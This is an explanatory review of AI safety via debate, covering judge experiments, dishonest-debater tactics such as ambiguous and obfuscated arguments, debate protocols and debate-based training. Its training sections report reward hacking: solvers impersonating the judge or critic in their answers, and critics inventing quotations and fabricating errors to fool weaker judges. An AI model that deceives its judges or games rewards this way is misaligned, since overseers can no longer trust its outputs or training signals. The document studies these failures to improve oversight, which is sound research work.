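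Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%, and a judge in the minority was about ten times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed models. Those judges were also assigned different backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

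### Persuasive presentation

In the October 2026 experiment on rhetorical tactics, Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the story and could not invent facts, while the judges saw only the debate. Judges earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

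In most of the debates, one side used one of four tactics: extra length, jargon, faulty logic, or anchoring (getting the judge to rely on the first information they hear). That side was right in some debates and wrong in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the tactic from the effect of the truth. Overall, judgments shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a tactic (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

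The estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people saw each. The experiment is good evidence that presentation can sway judges, but not that any particular tactic does. The researchers also kept only versions that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt at persuasion might have less effect.

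Perhaps more worrying, only about 51% of the 72 people who read debates without any of these tactics identified the culprit. These judges could not tell who was right even from plain arguments, so rhetoric could not have made them much less accurate.

Experience judging debates did not protect people from the tactic, and neither did familiarity with it. About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could afterwards identify the side that had used a tactic. They were less likely than others to have chosen that side (48% versus 63%), but no more likely to be right. That makes sense because the honest side used the tactics half the time, so a judge who marks down every wordy argument will mark down some true ones.

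Judges were also right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first two stories may just have been easier. Switching the order within each story would distinguish between these explanations.

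The two 2026 studies differ on whether confident judges tend to be right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Giving confident judges more weight would have helped in the first study and might have hurt in the second. Developers would need to check whether confident judges are more accurate in their own setting before giving them more weight.

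### Is this accurate enough to train on?

The table gives accuracy after debate in the main human experiments, along with what the debaters could use as evidence.

| | Evidence the debaters could offer | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotes from a hidden story | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotes from a hidden story | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations of sources | 70% |
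| Carro and colleagues | Their own statements | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues, no added tactics | Their own statements about a hidden story | 51% |

Besides the difference in evidence, the judges in the top two rows had weeks or months of practice, while those in the bottom two each judged a single debate, apart from a short practice round in Liu and colleagues' study. Practice and the difficulty of the questions could each account for part of the gap.

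Training amplifies small majorities, so a training signal does not have to be right nearly every time. If 57.6% of people choose the true answer to a question and τ is 0.1, a system that initially gave each of two answers half the time would learn to give the true one about 96% of the time.

Training amplifies mistaken majorities too, and these can be large. Among the people who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, 72% were right about a missing quarterback and 29% about a missing briefcase. The same training would multiply the odds of the truth by roughly 13,000 in the first case and divide them by nearly 8,000 in the second. Developers therefore need to know the share of questions on which most judges are wrong. They can't learn this from either study, because Carro and colleagues spread 92 judges over 100 claims, about one for each, and Liu and colleagues used only four stories.

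These debaters also probably didn't argue well enough to test the hypothesis, since neither 2026 study trained them to win. Claude Opus 4.5 had 300 words in total to make its case and could not show the judge anything that would prove it was telling the truth. A better honest debater might have raised the 57.6%, while a better dishonest one might have lowered it, along with the 84% and 88% in the earlier studies. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

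The most informative experiment would let both debaters improve and measure whether judges become more or less accurate. Khan and colleagues came closest and found that accuracy rose, but they used AI judges for that test and gave the debaters verified quotes. Later studies have trained AI debaters to win, again mostly in front of AI judges. A similar test with human judges would need to be larger than those so far. If judges' true accuracy is 57.6%, a study needs about 340 judges to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than chance, and several times more to identify the kinds of question on which they don't.

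## How can a dishonest debater win, and which rules prevent it?

Debaters who practise will find whatever wins, including tricks that the rule-writers did not anticipate. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for such tricks by holding debates between people and changing the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. The debate questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

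The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates fell short, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could talk to the debaters. Liars ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. For example, when an honest debater asked what would happen if an iceberg's density varied from place to place, the liar asked what "varying" meant and added a new question to change the subject.

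The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, each debater made a few short claims and objected to the other's claims, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. The winner of the last and narrowest round won the debate. This made evasion harder, but each argument had to fit into 250 characters, and dishonest debaters began to exploit the ambiguity of short statements.

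### Cross-examining a saved copy

The ice cube can illustrate the problem. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. Melting doesn't change the weight of the ice, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the water level stays the same. Suppose a liar argues that it rises because "the bubble makes the ice lighter, so it displaces less water than it melts into". "Lighter" could mean two things:

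- Lighter than a solid cube of the same size. This is true but irrelevant, because a cube with a bubble also melts into less water.
- Lighter than the same amount of ice without a bubble. This would support the liar's answer, but it is false.

A dishonest debater can make an ambiguous claim that is true in one sense and false in another. They can say they meant the true version if the honest debater disputes the claim, and switch to the false version if the honest debater disputes what follows from it.

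Cross-examination prevents the switch. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the reply to the judge. The copy has no information about the later debate, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater a fixed argument to attack, or risk giving contradictory answers.

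The rules let the opponent ask fresh copies the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If each copy picked one of the two meanings at random, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512, so the opponent could almost always show the judge a contradiction. A dishonest questioner could also use this rule to quote the clumsiest of ten honest answers.

People can't be copied the way AI systems can, so Barnes and colleagues describe teams of two as one substitute for a saved copy. They thought cross-examination helped in practice but gave no figures. UK AISI notes that later experiments with people, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, have not used cross-examination, and wants researchers to test whether the benefit holds up.

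Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list several other tricks and the rules they adopted in response:

| Trick | Rule |
|---|---|
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | The honest debater can make "which answer do these claims support?" the subject of the next round |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the subject of the next round costs a debater some of their score |
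| Overstating how certain a claim is | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of simply winning or losing |

The last rule matters because rewarding debaters only for winning encourages exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98% of the time. With logarithmic scoring, the liar gets ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, more than the honest debater when the claim is true and ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, less when it is false. On average, the liar scores about 0.09 lower.

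### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination makes liars commit to a meaning, but it doesn't help if they don't know where their own argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument "obfuscated". Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the false step.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly show with a test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,024 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false.

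In the earlier debate about a list of payments, Bob won by repeatedly choosing the half with the wrong total. Here he can't tell which half is wrong. If he guesses at each of ten halvings, he reaches the false claim in 1 debate out of 1,024. In the others, he disputes a true claim and Alice wins. For a number this large, each range would need many more than ten splits before a person could check it, so his real chances are far worse.

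The judge could side with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, but then a liar could defeat any long, honest argument by saying the same thing. In both cases, almost every step the judge might check is correct. Even an honest debater is rarely certain. If Alice were 99.9% sure of each of 1,024 independent steps, the chance that all were right would be only 36%.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that Alice cannot know her claims are true without searching for the factors. Dishonest physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, a liar picks a related claim that is about 50% likely to be true if the liar's answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. The flaw is in the claim if the claim is false, and in the inference if the claim is true. Each repetition adds more steps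 where the flaw could be.

The researchers could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where liars had easier tricks. Still, people had found it without special training, so an AI system rewarded for winning might find it too.

The problem undermines the theoretical results that two perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE and that cross-examination lets them settle a larger class. These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that real debaters can establish only what they have enough computing power to verify. A judge can trust a long argument if the debaters can check all of it, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no such argument behind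 them. For example, an expert may be right because of long experience but unable to explain their reasoning in steps a layperson could follow.

### Writing out every step

One repair is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Alice writes out her whole argument at the start, in steps small enough for a person to judge, instead of splitting claims into smaller ones. Bob looks for a false step, and the judge checks only the one he points to. This guarantees that an honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computing, while the judge does much less work than either debater.

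Alice's trick with the ranges no longer works. She would have to write out a division for every possible factor, which is far more than any computer could do. Bob can write out his quick test in full, so he can prove that the number is not prime.

The guarantee assumes that the full argument is short enough to write out. For software, the AI system would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, consider this a significant sacrifice, because the original game let debaters go straight to the part they disagreed about. Their alternative keeps that advantage by letting Bob express uncertainty.

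### Prover–estimator debate

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
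5. After several rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

Alice can also gain or lose points during the debate by predicting whether Bob's new estimates will imply a higher or lower probability for the claim under discussion than he gave it before. This gives Bob a reason to keep his estimates consistent.

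Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor, and neither debater knows which one does. Bob says that exactly one of her ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, and a person then judges whether the claim is true. She gains 10 points if it is true and loses 90 if it is false. Her average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, so the obfuscation earns her nothing. Alice could gain if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw was, but the researchers prove that Bob can match what she knows with a limited amount of extra computation.

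The paper guarantees that an honest Alice can always win if her argument is stable and she splits the question into subclaims that the AI system can answer. It also guarantees that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can answer the subclaims.

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims have only a small effect on its conclusion. The number ρ measures the largest such effect. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong.

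Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of studies on whether a drug works. Suppose 40 of 60 studies say it does. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If ten chosen at random are wrong, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the majority has a 100% chance of disappearing. The second probability is four times the first, so ρ is 4. In Alice's argument about the 1,024 ranges, one false claim is enough to defeat the conclusion. Each claim needs only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one, so ρ is 1,024.

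This protocol rejects correct arguments if they are too fragile, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The researchers see this as erring on the side of safety. They argue that people should be suspicious when a conclusion depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. Mathematical proofs are often fragile in this way, so the researchers suggest that debaters could submit the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof-checking program and debate the rest.

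The formal guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of subclaims, guaranteeing that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly once training has settled down requires the AI system to be able to answer the subclaims on all but about 4 questions in 100,000. The arguments must be stable just as often. Training might work under weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

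Bob's task could also require a lot of computation. The bound on his computation grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. Eightfold growth compounds to a factor of about 500 for three subclaims and a billion for ten, so the protocol needs to split questions into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for finding one is impractical because it requires access to the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

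The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake, and a July 2026 revision fixes it. UK AISI lists the protocol as untested and wants experiments with people, including tests of how much small changes affect the outcome.

### How few human judgments are enough?

Human time is limited, so a debate should leave as little as possible for a person to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) cut this to 23 bits for about a million logical operations, and proved that judges can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read about 20 bits. If the judge can choose bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time, this could fall to about 17 at best.

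The judge reads these bits to make one small decision. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always find the false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the number of bits stays this low for realistic debaters, or when the judge answers questions about values instead of checking a logical operation.

A debate that depends on one human decision requires little work from the judge. But the debaters choose which step the judge decides, and if the judge gets that step wrong, the wrong side wins.

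### When people are wrong in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of the questions with whatever he likes.

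If Bob is a strong debater, he will overrule the answers Alice needs most, so she can win only if her argument would survive any set of human errors of that size. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, she loses. If it depends on a majority of 101 answers, and 70 support her, Bob can reduce her support only to 60, so she still wins.

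Bob can't list every answer he would overrule, because there are too many possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, as in cross-examination. For each question, the debaters ask the copy whether it would overrule the human answer, then reset it. To check that Bob stays within his limit, they also give the copy a random sample of questions. If ε is 1%, it should overrule at most about 100 of 10,000 answers. The difficulty is that the copy has to know how to respond before seeing the debate.

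Whether the guarantee is useful also depends on which questions the 1% error rate is measured on. Suppose people get 10,000 out of a million ordinary questions wrong. If trained debaters learn to end every debate on one of 5,000 questions from those 10,000, people will be wrong about every question that decides a debate, even though they are still right about 99% of ordinary questions.

If ε refers to ordinary questions, the assumption about people is true, but Bob can overrule all 5,000 questions because they are only 0.5% of the million. This stops a dishonest Alice from winning, but it also stops an honest Alice whose argument leads to the same questions. If ε refers to the questions that decide debates, Bob can overrule only 1% of them, or 50 if they are equally common. This preserves honest arguments, but it makes the assumption about people false, since people are wrong about all 5,000.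 Developers can record which questions their debaters end on, but they may not know which questions count as ordinary.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε, since many of these questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's. He also worried that Bob could overrule every answer relevant to one particular question, because those answers would be a tiny fraction of all possible answers.

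Irving gave two replies about how to measure ε. Developers could pay teams with more expertise and time to answer a sample of questions. Comparing their answers with the usual ones would give a rough estimate of ε, though it would miss any mistakes the expert teams also make. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until debate stopped making progress on a useful task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate debate can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's real error rate may be higher.

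### Juries with different blind spots

Another response is to use several judges who make different mistakes. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) gives the theoretical case for this, as summarised by Carro and colleagues. Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors. A diverse jury could make this harder, because a trick that works on one member may not work on the others, but it does not protect against a bias that all the jurors share.

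Suppose three jurors are each wrong on 10% of questions. If they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is also wrong on 10%. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If their errors never overlap, the majority is always right.

But debaters don't pick questions at random. If they can learn to steer debates into the 2.8%, they can still win every time, so a jury's average accuracy is a poor measure of its safety. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore argue for judging a jury by its performance on the worst claims debaters could bring. The jury experiments by Carro and colleagues measured only average performance, because the researchers had assigned the claims in advance.

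AI jurors would be cheaper than people, but their errors overlap heavily. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of AI judges built from the same model, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On one benchmark, it was 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. By a standard formula from survey sampling, 101 jurors with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Combining models from different families did not make the errors independent, at least when every model received the same prompt. Counting the jurors' votes would therefore make the verdict look much better supported than it is, just as counting research papers would if they shared a mistaken assumption.

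### What a safety case would still have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to establish before they could rely on debate in this way. Four conditions come on top of the debate game itself:

- **Training explores enough strategies.** Two debaters might settle into not exposing each other's mistakes, and training would never reveal that honesty could win. Evidence that neither debater could gain much by trying something new would count against this, but the researchers do not yet know how to guarantee it.
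- **Obfuscated arguments do not win.** The sketch relies on a protocol that requires stability, so developers would have to show that the arguments they care about are stable.
- **Human judgments are good enough.** People, or models that imitate them, must reward correct answers reliably on the questions that debates actually reach.
- **Training continues while the system is in use.** The first three conditions are meant to ensure that training rewards the right behaviour. A system can still behave differently in new situations, and further training would correct it when it did.

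Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a debater might hide information in its subclaims. A debater can often split a question in many valid ways, and a dishonest one could choose among them for its own purposes. They say the sketch still has "a lot more holes to fill".

Even if developers met all these conditions, the argument would apply only where no single mistake does great harm. Suppose a system gives a million answers and one in 10,000 is seriously wrong. That makes 100 bad answers, which may be acceptable if people can undo the damage and retrain the system. But if one of those answers could cause a catastrophe, retraining would come too late.

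## Does training AI systems by debate work better than ordinary feedback?

A judge who does well on finished debates may still be a poor source of reward for training. In most studies of judging, researchers count correct verdicts while the debaters stay the same. During training, each verdict makes the debaters do more of whatever won, which pushes them toward arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes.

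Suppose a system faces a problem it cannot solve. The judge accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but it accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. Before training, only one answer in 1,000 contains the phrase. A researcher who tested the judge on 1,000 answers would see the phrase about once and conclude that the judge is wrong 10% of the time. But if the reward is the judge's acceptance rate and τ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of using the phrase by exp(0.9/0.1), or about 8,100. Nearly 90% of answers then contain the phrase, and the judge is wrong about 90% of the time. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes this weakness in AI judges that have no reference answer. These judges measure how plausible an answer is, and a system trained against them finds the wrong answers they accept.

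Users of a system trained by debate would get only its first answer, so success depends more on whether training improves those answers than on whether the judge picks the right debater.

### The first training runs

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training a model to debate significantly improved the judge's accuracy, which a 2023 project at Anthropic had failed to do. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge could not read. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and the researchers used the judge's confidence at the end of the debate to determine which version worked better. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, further trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael, Khan and their colleagues.

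Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent had no clear effect on accuracy. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants repeated themselves more. The debaters' win rates with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with a second AI judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

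Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the evidence for both answers side by side, and little from the debaters' replies to each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a system to choose better answers.

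### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that at Google DeepMind. Their debates worked as follows:

1. The solver reads a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker AI judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
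4. Training adjusts the solver and the critic to earn more reward. The judge never changes.

One model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

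For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw the solution without a critique. They also trained it directly on the correct answers, to estimate how well it could do with a perfect judge.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
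| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Ordinary RLAIF scored 72.63, debate scored 74.74, and training on correct answers scored 77.30. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the 4.67-point gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on correct answers.

That percentage is uncertain, partly because the researchers trained on correct answers only once. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of their 95% interval, the same 2.11 points would close about 66% of the gap. They also calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than ordinary RLAIF's, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

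After the peak, the solver trained with ordinary RLAIF began adding comments impersonating the judge or a critic to its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought the system was still improving.

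With a critic, the solver did not develop most of these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability by the correlation between the verdicts and the truth rather than by accuracy, because a judge that approved everything would still look accurate when most solutions were correct.

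On a task without known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they do not know when to stop training. A method that stays near its peak would help them more than the extra two points. But debate also trained more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of each batch trained the solver's answers. Some of the delay in reward hacking might come from this slower learning. Running ordinary RLAIF at the same lower rate would help show how much.

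Other ways of helping the judge did worse. Reward hacking set in faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it scored one at a time. Requiring solutions in short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and reward hacking still eventually occurred.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. One likely reason is that when a solver loses whatever it writes, correct and wrong solutions both earn close to zero, so it can't learn from the reward to prefer correct ones.

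The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for every possible critique. The researchers restored the balance by penalising critiques over a set length. Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, though, and if the critic can't explain a subtle mistake, the judge may reward it. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

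One version of the critic's prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but this instruction lost much of its effect during training. The critic often followed it early on, but it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out steps the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real.

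When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned from the reward to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, with or without a critic. They consider this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a goal a model has already learned.

### When the critic learns to fool the judge

A similar 2026 project had a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training.

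The projects differed in several ways. Wells and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, and easier problems, most of which the model could already solve and judge correctly before training. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting how long it could reason. The DeepMind team used harder problems, which left more room to improve at both solving and criticising. That may explain the different results, but it is hard to know which difference mattered.

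A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 75% to 65%. But if the solver gets a reward of 1 for each accepted solution, a correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so training still favors correct solutions.

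Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When they also told the critic to mislead the judge, it fabricated arithmetic errors and the judge believed them. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

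Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they discard its output after training. But the same model plays the solver, so it might learn to bluff in its answers too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a model rewarded for cheating in one setting could become more willing to cheat in others. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce this risk but double the memory needed.

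### Does the critic have to be trained?

Training a critic is expensive, so it would help to know whether a fixed critic is enough. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this without training any models. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. They then imitated training by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best with a weaker judge.

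On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference, which suggests a fixed critic might be enough. Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that the critic has to be trained alongside the solver, after fixed critics did no better than ordinary RLAIF in their preliminary runs.

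The two results may be compatible. In a long training run, a solver faces the same critic thousands of times, so it can learn what that critic misses and find a trick that works on every problem. Selecting from 50 solutions to one problem cannot teach it such a trick. Arcadia Alignment also notes that training the critic might start to help only once the solver has learned to exploit a fixed critic.

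Any critic still has to tell the judge something useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of debater and judge models without training them, and let the critic agree or disagree with the solution. In three of the pairs, adding the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before. This pattern is useful for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it.

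In the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, the judges also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same team, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), later added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. Developers could test both conditions with little effort before a training run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows which published tricks a system will exploit when it trains against a given judge, so developers could also check a judge for known weaknesses, though this would not reveal a trick nobody has seen yet.

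Rebuttals by the solver made no measurable difference in the experiment with five pairs. In DeepMind's training runs, they helped the weakened judge but not the standard one. A solver trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal came close to the accuracy of one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

Models are harder to train with more elaborate debate rules. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) tested prover–estimator debate on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover barely changed during training. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that model size alone does not explain the failure. But their provers often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it, so the experiment is weak evidence about how capable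 models would do.

### No human judges and no known use in production

No published project appears to have trained debaters on live human verdicts. The closest is the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, whose AI judge was trained on people's earlier decisions. Their design needed about 20,000 verdicts for a single small model, which would have taken people more than 3,300 hours at ten minutes per debate. A model that imitates human judges saves this time, but it makes its own errors, which the debaters can find.

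Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to become more important in training, while people design the debate rules and audit the results instead of judging answers themselves. Carro and colleagues urge caution about fully automated training because debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker AI judges. But their study did not use trained debaters, so it does not show whether people would remain more reliable than AI judges during training.

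Leading developers do not seem to rely on debate yet. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is no documented case of a leading developer using oversight methods such as debate in production, though some may use debate without saying so.

Mathematics is also a favourable test because each problem has one correct answer and a critic can point to the line where a solution goes wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to be much worse at telling sound arguments from merely persuasive or flattering ones when a question is subjective. For their next experiments on tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful AI judge that plays no part in training. On a question of values, this would show whether the system had moved closer to that judge's answers,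 which may differ from those people would give after reflection.

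## Which other feedback methods make up for human limits?

Debate is one of several ways to get reliable judgments from people with limited knowledge, time and attention. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* names iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as alternatives, and focuses on debate only so that it can cover one method in depth. Both alternatives break a hard task into easier ones. Other methods give raters an AI assistant, make better use of their time and confidence, correct for their biases, or let them test a single adviser's claims.

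### Breaking a question into parts

Choosing between two designs for a city's transit system takes more reasoning than one person can do. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for such questions. A person works with copies of the AI system that they are training:

1. The person splits the question into subquestions.
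2. Copies of the system answer them.
3. The person combines these into an overall answer.
4. The system learns to give that overall answer directly.
5. The person uses the improved system to tackle harder questions.

The system starts by answering at random, so the person can only answer simple questions. Once the system has learned those, its answers help the person with slightly harder ones. To save time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

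The researchers tested this on five artificial tasks. In one, the system had to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. The question of where it is after 32 shuffles can be split in two by asking where it is after 16, and then where an item starting from there would be after 16 more. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split each kind of question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiment does not show whether people can split up real questions.

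For the transit system, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the designs' usefulness, costs and risks, and dividing each of these further. Suppose one copy forecasts 50,000 trips a day at a fare of $2. Another calculates that 50,000 trips at $3 would cover the system's daily cost of $150,000. A person could check each answer separately, find both correct, and miss that they assume different fares. The two answers don't combine into a workable plan, because at $2 the system takes in only $100,000 a day, and at $3 fewer people would use it.

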